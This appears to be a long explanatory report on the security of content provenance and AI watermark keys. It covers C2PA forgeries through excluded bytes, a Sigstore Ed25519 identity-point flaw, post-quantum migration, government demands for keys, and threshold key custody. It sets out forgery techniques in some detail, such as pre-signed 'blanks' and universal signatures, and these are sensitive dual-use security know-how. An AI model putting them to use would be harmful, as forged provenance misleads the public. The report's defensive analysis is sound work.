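C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash. It has to allow this in some form, because the signed record usually sits inside the file, and a signer can't hash a record that doesn't exist yet. Some formats also contain checksums that change when software inserts the record. But the signer decides what to exclude, and Buchanan excluded all 3,995,383 bytes, so the record contained the hash of an empty input.

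On 28 August 2026, hours before a lottery draw, Buchanan photographed a ticket, then signed the picture and obtained a genuine timestamp from a correctly functioning timestamp authority. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the photograph. The signature and timestamp still matched, and none of the validators that Buchanan could find reported anything unusual.

The researcher Neal Krawetz had already pointed out in June 2025 that anyone could change the excluded bytes without detection. Buchanan added that a dishonest signer can exclude everything on purpose. C2PA's specification says that changes to excluded data must not alter how the file is interpreted, but it makes the signing software responsible for ensuring this, and a forger controls that software.

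The finding has a consequence for stolen keys that Buchanan didn't test, so what follows is inference. The thief who copies the newspaper's key on 1 March doesn't need to decide what to forge before the revocation. The thief can sign blanks, each with a real timestamp and a stapled "good" answer, and fill them in later. One blank an hour until 1 June would give

92 × 24 = 2,208 blanks

In July, the thief learns which spring events have become important and has a blank dated within an hour of each. If the authority dates the revocation from 1 June, all the blanks remain valid. The thief could also sell them, because a buyer doesn't need the key to fill one in. The buyer only has to make the finished file the right length, which padding can do. The authority therefore has more reason to date the revocation from March than the 50 known forgeries alone, because the June date also allows an unlimited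 number of new ones.

Blanks are easier to recognise than ordinary forgeries, though, because the record must list the bytes it excludes. An updated validator could reject all blanks, including those signed before the update. Buchanan warns that partial exclusions are harder to judge, since a small change in the wrong place can alter a whole picture, and recommends that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may leave out. Validators would then have to enforce those limits.

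### A ten-minute certificate that never expired

Sigstore had a related flaw, which the software security company Chainguard made public on 3 December 2026. It involved Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. A signature in this algorithm has two parts, R and S, and the verifier checks that

S × B = R + h × A

Here B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key, and h is a hash that depends on the message. The message affects the result only through h × A. The curve's identity point works like zero in ordinary addition, and multiplying it by any number gives the identity point again. If A is the identity point, h × A adds nothing whatever the message is, so a signature that satisfies the equation for one message satisfies it for every message.

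Sigstore accepted the identity point as a public key. An attacker with a stolen login token could get a ten-minute certificate for that key, make the universal signature, which is valid for any program, and have it timestamped. Because Sigstore's timestamp covers the signature rather than the program, the attacker could attach both to new programs for years. Verifiers would conclude that someone had signed each program during those ten minutes.

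Chainguard found the flaw with an AI system that tests open-source software and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for three programming languages the same day. As Chainguard points out, neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, which is why tests of each part had missed the problem.

Sigstore's software had other date-handling bugs in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a library that didn't check whether a timestamp fell within the lifetime of certain long-lived keys. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48816*, another library took the time from a part of a log entry that the log's proof didn't protect, so an attacker could choose the time. A system that relies on expiry instead of revocation needs correct date checks, which are evidently easy to get wrong.

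C2PA also allows Ed25519, and its newer type of timestamp also covers the signature. Nobody appears to have reported the same flaw in Content Credentials. C2PA's certificate authorities should still refuse to certify the identity point as a public key, since the check takes almost no effort.

### Keys that can't sign for the past

A forward-secure signature scheme protects old signatures even if they have no timestamp. The public key stays the same for years, but the private key changes at the end of each period, say every midnight. The software calculates the new private key from the old one with a function that is easy to run forwards and impractical to reverse, then deletes the old key:

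k₂ = f(k₁), k₃ = f(k₂), and so on

Each signature includes the number of the day it was made, and the verifier uses that number to check the signature. A thief who copies the key on day 60 can calculate the keys for later days, but not for earlier ones.

Bellare and Miner (1999) built an early version in *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme*. Their private key is a set of numbers, and each update squares them modulo a large number N. Recovering an earlier key means finding square roots modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. The owner discards N's prime factors at the start.

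In the example, every picture the newspaper signed through 28 February could remain valid, with or without a timestamp. That would help photographers who work offline, but not with the three months after the theft, when the thief and the newspaper could both produce correct signatures for the same days. The newspaper would also have to delete every copy of its old keys, because a thief who found a forgotten backup of January's key could sign for January and any time since.

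None of the signature algorithms that C2PA allows is forward-secure. Signers can get much the same protection by using a new ordinary key and certificate every day and destroying the old key, and Google's Pixel phones use a new key for each picture. A forward-secure algorithm is therefore mainly attractive for a device that can't contact a certificate authority for months.

### When the algorithm fails

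Revocation deals with one bad key at a time. After Helme and others showed that anyone could calculate eight of eMudhra's keys, browsers blocked those eight. If the mathematics behind a signature algorithm failed, an attacker might be able to calculate every key that used it. Certificate authorities, timestamp authorities and the servers that answer status checks all sign with such keys, so the attacker could forge revocation answers and timestamps too.

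On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

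The public therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows ECDSA, Ed25519 and a form of RSA, none of which is post-quantum. C2PA plans to move to ML-DSA, which is post-quantum, but doesn't appear to have set a date.

Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) reported that a standard had been published for using ML-DSA in COSE, the format in which C2PA stores its signatures. This removes one technical obstacle to using ML-DSA in C2PA. Neighbouring projects have moved faster. Two software companies exchanged the first PDF signed with ML-DSA in May 2025, according to the PDF Association, and PDF vendors agreed that year to add ML-DSA and a second post-quantum algorithm to their specification. Sigstore (2025) published a post-quantum plan that covers its timestamp authority as well as its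 signing keys. Transparency.dev reports that one transparency-log program already accepts ML-DSA keys.

An AI company can't make this change to its Content Credentials on its own. C2PA validators have to reject any algorithm that isn't on C2PA's lists, so a picture signed only with ML-DSA would fail validation today. Anthropic and OpenAI could finish moving everything else by mid-2027 and still be signing pictures with an older algorithm if C2PA hasn't added a newer one to its lists. Validators that never receive updates would be a problem for much longer, as with eMudhra's keys.

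Old pictures need a different remedy because their original signatures can't be upgraded to a better algorithm. The usual remedy is to renew the timestamp before the old algorithm fails. A timestamp authority uses a post-quantum key to sign a hash of the whole file, including its old signature and timestamp. Suppose it does this in 2027 and attackers learn to forge the old signatures in 2029. The new timestamp still proves that the file existed in 2027, when attackers couldn't have forged its signature. Renewing after 2029 would be too late, because honest files and forgeries would look the same.

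Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification doesn't handle timestamp renewal well. A validator that finds a valid timestamp in the original signature ignores any later one. If it finds no valid timestamp there and uses a later one, the date must fall within the lifetime of the signer's certificate, so a picture signed in 2025 with a one-year certificate and timestamped again in 2027 would fail.

The lists of algorithms have no dates either. C2PA can move a weak algorithm to a "deprecated" list, but validators will still accept its signatures, including new forgeries. If C2PA removes the algorithm altogether, validators will reject every old picture that used it. C2PA needs a rule that validators accept a weak algorithm's signature only when a sound timestamp shows that the signature existed before a cut-off date.

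Archives don't have to wait for that rule. A newspaper can combine the hashes of all its signed pictures into a single value, as a transparency log does, and have that value timestamped with a post-quantum signature. It could also print the value in the next day's edition. The dated copies in libraries would prove that the archive existed by that date, without relying on a signature algorithm.

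## What governments can demand of key holders

A government doesn't have to steal a key if it can order the holder to cooperate. It could make five demands of an AI company, a camera maker or a certificate authority:

| Demand | What it would do to public trust | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | The government could forge marks or signatures, so nobody could fully rely on a match | Hardly ever, unless someone exposes a forgery or the holder shuts down |
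| Test this content | The mark stays reliable, but people may avoid AI tools for sensitive writing | No, though the provider can count the requests |
| Sign something false | One exposed case would cast doubt on everything the signer has signed | Sometimes, if a witness, an original file or a public log contradicts it |
| Leave content unmarked | A missing mark would mean even less than it does now | Almost never, because plenty of AI content has no mark anyway |
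| Keep the order secret | People couldn't rule out any of the other demands, so a rumor could do as much harm as an order | Only through a leak, a court case or a sudden change in a product |

No government is publicly known to have ordered anyone to hand over or misuse a watermark or content-signing key. Such orders are often secret, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The closest precedents involve email, phones and website certificates.

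### Lavabit's private keys

Lavabit was an American email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a court order to record the times, senders and recipients of one user's emails, but not their contents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, eventually let the FBI install its recording device, but most of what it captured was unreadable without the private keys that protected customers' connections. Lavabit had only five key pairs for all its users, so the keys that exposed that user's traffic would expose everyone else's too.

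Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order, or earlier if his schedule allowed. According to the appeal judgment, Agee's *In Re* (2014), the government refused because it wanted the data in real time and couldn't check what a hostile company gave it. The court then ordered Lavabit to surrender the keys. Levison supplied an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type, and the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later he handed over usable keys and closed the company.

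The order rested on two laws. One requires companies to give technical help with recording devices of this kind, and the other allows warrants for data held by internet companies. Lavabit lost its appeal in April 2014 because it hadn't raised its main arguments in the lower court, so the judges never decided whether either law allows the government to demand keys. EFF, an American digital rights group, had argued that the demand was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. Another company could still make that argument if it raises it at the first hearing.

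Agee also notes that someone with Lavabit's private key could impersonate its server. The FBI had permission only to record one person's email traffic, and the court trusted it not to use the keys for anything else. An order for a watermark key would create the same problem, because a key that police obtained for detection would usually let them forge the mark as well. That ability would also weaken the prosecution's evidence, because a defendant could claim that the police had added the watermark, and no test of the text could prove otherwise.

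### Britain's key-disclosure law

In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police and intelligence agencies, usually with a judge's permission, order someone to make lawfully obtained data readable. The recipient can normally supply the readable data and keep the key. An agency can demand the key itself only in special circumstances and with a senior official's approval. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The order can also require secrecy, and revealing it can lead to up to five years in prison.

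The Act exempts any key that its owner intends only for generating electronic signatures and has never used for anything else. A well-managed content-signing key should therefore be exempt, which is a good reason not to use it for any other purpose.

The law on watermark keys is less certain. They don't produce electronic signatures in the ordinary sense, so the exemption probably doesn't cover them. But the power may not reach them anyway, because it applies to data that people can't read without a key, and anyone can read a watermarked paragraph. A government lawyer could reply that the hidden pattern is unreadable without the key. No court appears to have considered the question.

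### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The order required Apple to write software without that protection, so the FBI could try every passcode by computer. Apple would also have to sign the software, because an iPhone won't run system software without Apple's signature.

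The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. Apple argued that Congress had never given courts this power, and that forcing a company to write and sign code was compelled speech. The day before the hearing, the government said someone had shown the FBI another way to get into the phone. It dropped the case a week later, after unlocking the phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request about a different iPhone, and the government abandoned its appeal when somebody supplied the passcode. No appeals court ruled on either order.

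In the San Bernardino case, the government came close to demanding a signing key. It wrote in a footnote to one of its briefs that the FBI could write the software itself if it had Apple's source code and private signing key. The government said it hadn't asked for them because it expected Apple to find that request even less acceptable, but it raised the possibility that Apple might prefer to hand them over, and cited Lavabit.

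An order to sign a false Content Credential would go further than the one Apple received. Apple's signature would have correctly identified the software to the phone as Apple's, but a signature on an invented photograph would deceive the public. The compelled-speech argument against such an order should therefore be stronger in an American court, though nobody has tested it.

A government could order a phone maker to sign altered system software for one phone that an intelligence agency owns. The phone would then sign whatever the agency gave it, including false photographs, much like the phones that Buchanan took over. The maker would not have to sign any photographs itself, and the phone's attestation might look normal because the software would carry the maker's real signature.

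### Compelled certificates

A government can also make demands of a certificate authority. In *Certified Lies*, Soghoian and Stamm (2010) described how an agency could compel an authority to issue a false certificate for a website, then use it to intercept people's connections. They had no direct evidence that this was happening, but they found products designed for it on sale to police and intelligence agencies. The cryptographer Blaze thought the products looked mature and mass-produced, which suggested that the practice was common.

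The website's owner never receives the order and so can't contest it. Visitors wouldn't have noticed either, because, as EFF explained at the time, a browser that had seen one authority certify Gmail thousands of times wouldn't warn them if a different one suddenly did. DigiNotar's intruder exploited the same weakness a year later.

A government could order a certificate authority in its territory to certify a key in a foreign newspaper's name. Certificate Transparency has made such a certificate much harder to hide on the web, but Content Credentials still lack that protection. Soghoian and Stamm wrote a browser add-on that remembered which country's authority had certified a site and warned the user if the country changed. A validator could do the same for newspapers, but it would miss an order to an authority in the usual country, which is the one a newspaper's own government would turn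 to first.

Some governments openly demand that people trust their certificates. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate that let the state read encrypted traffic. Browser makers blocked it the next month. A government could similarly require every validator sold in its territory to accept a national trust list. C2PA could keep that list's certificates off its own trust list, but it couldn't stop anyone from writing a validator that used the national one.

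### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a court order. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. The legal basis is section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

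The Washington Post revealed the notice that February. Companies may not disclose such notices even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). Apple soon stopped offering the feature in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* quotes Apple as saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would.

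The notice applied to Apple users worldwide. Computer Weekly reported that a court document indicated the notice covered everything people store in iCloud, not only data protected by the special feature. The document was based on "assumed facts", which let the case proceed without official confirmation. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued another order in September, limited to British users.

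The government also tried to hide the existence of Apple's legal challenge and keep the hearing off the public court list. The three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), refused. Apple's first claim ended in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

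On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the British government had given Apple a secret encryption notice. It found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't already learn elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

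Official confirmation that the notice existed therefore came more than 21 months after the first press report. Apple's customers could at least see that a feature had disappeared from their phones. If an AI company gave a government its watermark key, users would see no change in its products.

### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers a wider range of help, including removing electronic protection and modifying a service. An agency can ask a company to help voluntarily or order it to use a capability it already has. The government can also order a company to build a new capability if two ministers approve. Revealing an order without permission is punishable by up to five years in prison.

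The Act forbids orders that create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but it permits weaknesses aimed at particular people. Handing over a watermark key ought to count as systemic because the same key marks every customer's text, but a single false signature probably wouldn't. The Act also lets agencies ask for help in concealing a covert operation, but excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct from that help. A company could cite this exclusion to resist signing a false record, but the exclusion applies only to concealment, not to the other kinds of help the Act lists.

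China has required labels on AI content since 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on content that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell their users what they find. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge labels.

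China's labelling rules don't require companies to give the state their keys, but other Chinese laws give it considerable power to obtain them. The Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to provide decryption and other technical support in terrorism investigations. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. The Cryptography Law offers some protection by forbidding officials to demand source code and similar proprietary information from makers of commercial encryption products. But a company would have little chance of enforcing that ban against the security services, so people outside China should assume that the state can use any watermark key held there.

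### Legal ways to omit the mark

Governments sometimes have a good reason to want unmarked AI content. A detective posing as a member of a child abuse ring can't use a profile picture that any detector identifies as fake. The EU AI Act's marking duty doesn't apply where the law authorises a system's use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes at all.

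A government could also use the same exemption to produce unmarked propaganda, which outsiders couldn't distinguish from content whose mark somebody had removed. The damage is limited, since a government can already run a downloadable model that adds no watermark. It would mainly gain better pictures by ordering a leading AI company to exempt it.

China's rules let a user ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Other countries could adapt this safeguard. If AI companies had to record every exemption they gave a government, and a court or regulator kept a copy, an investigator could later find out whether a disputed video came from an official account. These records would have to last longer than six months, because a court case can take years.

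### Identity and the WITNESS report

A government may care more about who used a key than about the key itself. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS launched in July 2026, examines how Content Credentials could expose journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. It lists three ways this could happen: regulators misuse the technology, someone captures its architecture, or products implement it badly (WITNESS, 2026).

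In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) quotes one of the report's seven scenarios at length. A documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

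That scenario needs no government order, and better default settings would prevent it. The report's argument about legislation is more troubling. A government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. This wouldn't require any change to the C2PA specification, and software couldn't distinguish it from a legitimate use of identity records. A well-meaning regulator could do the same harm by making credentials compulsory without understanding what they reveal. A state could also collect records stored online and use their dates, places and device details to map a photographer's movements over several months.

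C2PA (2024) foresaw some of this in its own assessment of possible harms, which lists laws that force journalists to identify themselves and the use of stored records to track content. Its remedies include making credentials optional, letting creators control what they contain, and lobbying against bad laws. Of these, only lobbying would still help once a law had made credentials compulsory.

Leaving a signer's name out of a certificate does not always keep the signer anonymous. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that a certificate authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. If the authority knows who requested the certificate, a court can order it to identify that person. Using a new certificate for each picture doesn't prevent this.

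Paquin built a prototype that replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that a trusted authority certified the signer and that nobody has changed the picture, without revealing which certificate the signer used. A news agency could then publish a picture as the work of someone in its network without being able to identify the photographer, so no court could force it to name them. Existing validators can't check such a proof, and withdrawing one compromised photographer's pictures would be harder.

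### The case for lawful access

Governments have a reasonable case for some access. After the tribunal's ruling on Apple, a British government spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different. A court in a fraud trial may need to know whether an AI system wrote a disputed letter. An election authority may have only hours to find out whether a recording is fake. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread in which a party leader appeared to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers thought AI had probably generated it, but the media were in a pre-election quiet period.

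Neither the court nor the election authority needs the key, because the provider can run the test and return a signed result. A law could set a deadline and penalise false answers, which would avoid a repeat of Levison's offer to deliver data weeks later. Police may not need a court order to run a test, since law enforcement is already eligible to use Anthropic's detector.

When a provider is a party to the case, its word isn't enough, because it could lie about the detector's result. The court could send an independent expert to run the detector on the provider's machines, so that the prosecution would never hold the key. A law could also require providers to publish a hash of each watermark key when they start using it, to prevent them from substituting another key. The expert could then check that the key in the detector produces the published hash.

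Police could still abuse testing, for example by checking every leaflet from a protest movement for a watermark. A match wouldn't identify the author, but a search of the provider's account records might. Police should need a judge's approval for that search, even if they can run the watermark test without it.

### How well the defences work

A company can't surrender a key it doesn't have. If each camera creates its own key, the maker has none to hand over, and no order can make a company sign with an old key it has destroyed. A watermark provider can't avoid holding keys, because it needs even the old ones for detection.

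Governments have also found ways around the defence. In 2016 the FBI asked Apple to write new software, and in 2025 Britain required Apple to keep the ability to read its customers' data. As Lynch and Hanna explain, Google keeps no record that links a user to a certificate, but a law could similarly require it to start.

Dividing a key among holders in several countries, through threshold custody, helps only if no single government can compel the number of holders needed to use the key. The holders should be independent organisations, because a court can order a company to instruct its own staff abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. Allied governments may also help each other, so holders in Washington, London and Canberra would offer less protection than one might expect from three separate countries.

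Foreign law can occasionally help a company refuse a government's demand. Australia's Act gives companies a defence if complying in another country would break that country's law. If more countries made it a crime to forge provenance marks, a company with key holders in those countries would have a stronger reason to refuse.

Transparency logs can expose altered software as well as compelled certificates. Google publishes a log of the official system software for its Pixel phones, and anyone can check a phone's software against it. An agency that used an altered version on its own phone would keep that phone away from researchers, so the log would help only if Google's certificate authority refused phones whose software wasn't listed. A log of content signatures is less useful, because a government-ordered signature looks like any other entry. Nothing equivalent can show that a government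 has a watermark key.

Published counts of government orders are more useful for routine requests than for demands for watermark keys, because a single order for a key would be enough to compromise every text that the key marks. Australian law lets a company publish the number of orders it received over a period of at least six months. American companies can report national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so readers can't tell whether a company received no orders or one.

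Some companies instead regularly state that they have never received a certain kind of order, and drop the statement when it stops being true. An AI company could declare that it has never given a government a watermark key, signed a false record or left content unmarked on request. Courts have hardly tested whether a company under a secrecy order may drop such a statement. Nobody could rely on the statement if a government could force the company to keep repeating it.

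Legal challenges have a mixed record. Lavabit lost because it argued too late, and Apple's 2016 case ended before a ruling. The British tribunal rejected a government claim to secrecy, but a forged video can affect an election long before a court acts. An AI company can save time by preparing its objections before it receives an order. A newspaper whose name a government has misused can't do that, because the order goes to the certificate authority. Legislators could give the newspaper a chance to object by requiring the government to notify it afterwards, by a fixed deadline that only a judge could extend.

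## Who should hold the keys, and whether to divide them

A thief or government that wants a key has to get it from someone who holds it, so the choice of holder matters. At present the holder is nearly always the company that uses the key. The alternatives are a rival whose watermark the company adopts, an industry body, an independent custodian, a public authority, or the user's own device. A company can also divide a key among several holders, which works well for some keys but not at all for others.

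### The company that makes the content

The argument for leaving a watermark key with the AI provider is mostly practical. The provider needs the key to mark its content, so any other holder would have an extra copy. The provider also takes the blame for forgeries, which gives it a reason to be careful. Phan and colleagues agree that forgery is harder when the provider keeps the key and runs the detector itself, but they object that this creates a "trust bottleneck", because outside auditors have to rely on the provider's software or its word.

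Readers face a different problem. T J Thomson, who studies digital media at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that each AI service can detect only the patterns its own software created. That is still true of text. Anthropic uses Google's published method with its own key, and Android Authority quotes it as saying that another company's AI "would have a different key". *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI began adding its text watermark, textGrain, for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that researchers get access to the textGrain detector first. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay would have to approach each company separately, and would probably not qualify for access to every detector.

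Separate keys are inconvenient for the teacher, but they limit the damage from a leak. Someone who steals Anthropic's key can't forge Google's mark, even though both companies use nearly the same method.

### One company's watermark for several

For images and audio, by contrast, several companies use the same watermark, Google's SynthID. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio that July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it, and Google's public detector recognises marks from all four companies. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is coming.

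The advantage is that a journalist can check one website instead of four. People make about a million checks a day with Google's tools, according to company figures cited in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google can also offer detection to other companies without giving them a key. It has previewed such a service to partners including Shutterstock and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026).

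The disadvantage is that this concentrates risk in one company. By May 2026 Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos, and a theft of secrets from Google could cast doubt on a large share of them and on its partners' content. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have said which of them holds which secrets.

*SynthID-Image* rates internal use as the safest arrangement because Google can then tightly control access to its secret keys. When Google provides the watermark as a service, customers can see each picture before and after marking, which makes the mark easier to study, and they may also have access to secrets. Each picture carries a hidden message, called the payload, that shows which customer it came from.

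If each customer's payload depended on a different secret, a thief who broke into OpenAI could forge OpenAI's mark but not Nvidia's. Google could presumably still forge all of them. A company that adopts SynthID therefore has to trust Google, a competitor, to behave honestly, guard its systems and keep the service running.

### Industry bodies, custodians and devices

An industry body would at least be neutral between competitors. *SynthID-Image* concludes that watermarking can't establish where content came from unless all the major companies and governments adopt a common set of tools, and Thomson wants detectors that work across platforms. But if the body held every member's key, one break-in would expose them all, and it can coordinate shared tools without holding any. C2PA chooses which certificate authorities validators should trust without needing the authorities' private keys. A watermarking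 body could similarly run a directory of detectors, set rules for replacing keys and expel companies that broke them.

An independent custodian, such as a university or a specialised company, would answer Phan and colleagues' objection. It could test a disputed text without having a stake in the result, and it could keep old marks readable after a provider went out of business. But the custodian would be one more place to break into, possibly with a smaller security budget than the provider's. An expert sent by a court could do the testing without a second copy of the key, so a custodian is more useful as the holder of one part of a divided backup.

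A signing key that belongs to a single device can suitably be kept on that device, although Microsoft's study of media authentication favors cloud services. The user's device is a bad place for a shared watermark key, because any customer who extracted the key from software on a laptop could forge the provider's mark on anything. *SynthID-Image* notes that once the marking or detection software is public, marks become particularly easy to remove and false matches become the more important problem.

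### Key escrow

Governments have asked for central copies of keys before. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key. Other governments proposed key escrow, in which trusted third parties would keep copies of encryption keys and hand them over under a warrant. Industry and political resistance ended these efforts in 2000. After the FBI's director and the British prime minister renewed the call for access to encrypted messages, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued against it.

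"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on police access to encrypted data, argued that a store of keys attracts attackers, because anyone who steals the keys gets the same access as the police. It cited a then-recent attack on the US government's personnel office, in which many agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on that office and its security was weak. Chinese agents had also broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. An honest custodian may still be incompetent or employ a dishonest person.

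They point out that an escrow service has to keep its keys constantly available because police want answers quickly. It therefore can't keep them offline or split them among several people, as security engineers would normally do with such valuable keys. An election authority would have the same problem if it wanted its own copy of a watermark key so that it could test a recording within hours.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to watermark keys. Abelson and colleagues worried that escrow would stop companies from deleting encryption keys immediately after use, but a watermark provider has to keep its old keys for detection anyway. They also expected that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the new access features, but far fewer companies run large AI models. A stolen watermark key also doesn't let the thief read anyone's messages.

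A public authority that held a typical watermark key could forge marks as well as detect them. The best argument for giving it a copy is that a provider might refuse to run a test or lie about the result. Court-supervised testing would address that without handing over the key, and would provide the "front door", with court orders and clear legal guidance, that Comey, then the FBI director, said his agency wanted. It is also unclear which governments would get a copy. Abelson and colleagues considered such questions of jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle to escrow, and a provider that gave its key to one country would have trouble refusing the next.

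### Splitting a secret into shares

Copying a key to five custodians gives a thief five places to steal it. Dividing the key among them can instead force the thief to steal from several custodians. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a quadratic curve, and so on. To require three of five holders, the owner makes the secret k the starting value of a quadratic with two random coefficients:

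f(x) = k + ax + bx²

Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on up to f(5). All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts. With a toy secret of 7, coefficients a = 4 and b = 2, and the prime 17, the five shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with fixed weights of 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 24, which leaves 7 after dividing by 17

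Any other three holders can do the same with different weights. Two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, exactly one quadratic fits both that secret and their two points. This is true however much computing power they have, so advances in mathematics or quantum computers don't change it.

Shamir's method works well for backups. A provider could split a copy of each watermark key among its own vault, two law firms and two universities, and recover it if a fire destroyed the original. But the holders have to reassemble the key before anyone can use it, and whoever controls the computer they use can copy it. The person who split the key also had all of it.

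### Signing without ever assembling the key

A threshold signature lets a group sign without assembling the full key in one place. In FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020 and which became an internet specification in 2024, each member's share of the key stays on that member's own machine.

The holders can also create the key without anyone seeing it. Each one picks a random number and splits it among the group with Shamir's method. Each holder then adds up the pieces it received. These sums are shares of the private key, which is the total of all the random numbers and which nobody ever calculates.

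To sign a picture with private key a, three holders each pick a fresh random number rᵢ and publish the matching curve point. They combine those points into R, the first half of the signature, and calculate h, a hash that depends on R and the picture's record. Each holder then uses its share aᵢ and its weight wᵢ (3, −3 or 1 for the first three holders) to work out

Sᵢ = rᵢ + h × wᵢ × aᵢ

The weighted shares add up to the private key, so the sum of the three answers is S = r + h × a, where r is the sum of the random numbers. This is what one signer with the whole key would calculate. In FROST, each holder uses two random numbers instead of one, which blocks an attack in which a dishonest holder runs many signing sessions at once.

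The result is an ordinary signature. One version of FROST produces signatures that pass the standard Ed25519 check, and C2PA already allows Ed25519, so a newspaper could divide its key without anyone having to update a validator. Dividing a key would be harder with post-quantum signatures. With ML-DSA, which C2PA plans to adopt, a signer sometimes has to discard an attempt at a signature and start again, which is awkward to do jointly without revealing anything about the shares. Cryptographers have designed threshold versions of ML-DSA, but these are much newer than FROST.

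Threshold signing protects against copying of the key and against a single dishonest employee, but only if each holder independently checks what it signs. If an AI company splits its key among five servers that all approve whatever the image generator sends, an intruder who takes over the generator can still get valid signatures. At a newspaper, two editors could each hold a share of the key and look at the picture before signing. At an AI company, each server could separately confirm that the picture's hash appears in the generator's records.

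### How much division helps

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the thief gets at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

which is about one fortieth of the risk with a single holder. Now add a 1% chance of one event that exposes all five shares, such as a flaw in software they all use. The total becomes

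0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%

so the shared event accounts for about nine tenths of the risk. The table shows how the result changes with the number of holders who must cooperate. The last column assumes that each holder also has a 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day.

| Holders needed | Thief gets enough shares | The same, with a 1% shared event | Too few holders reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
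| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
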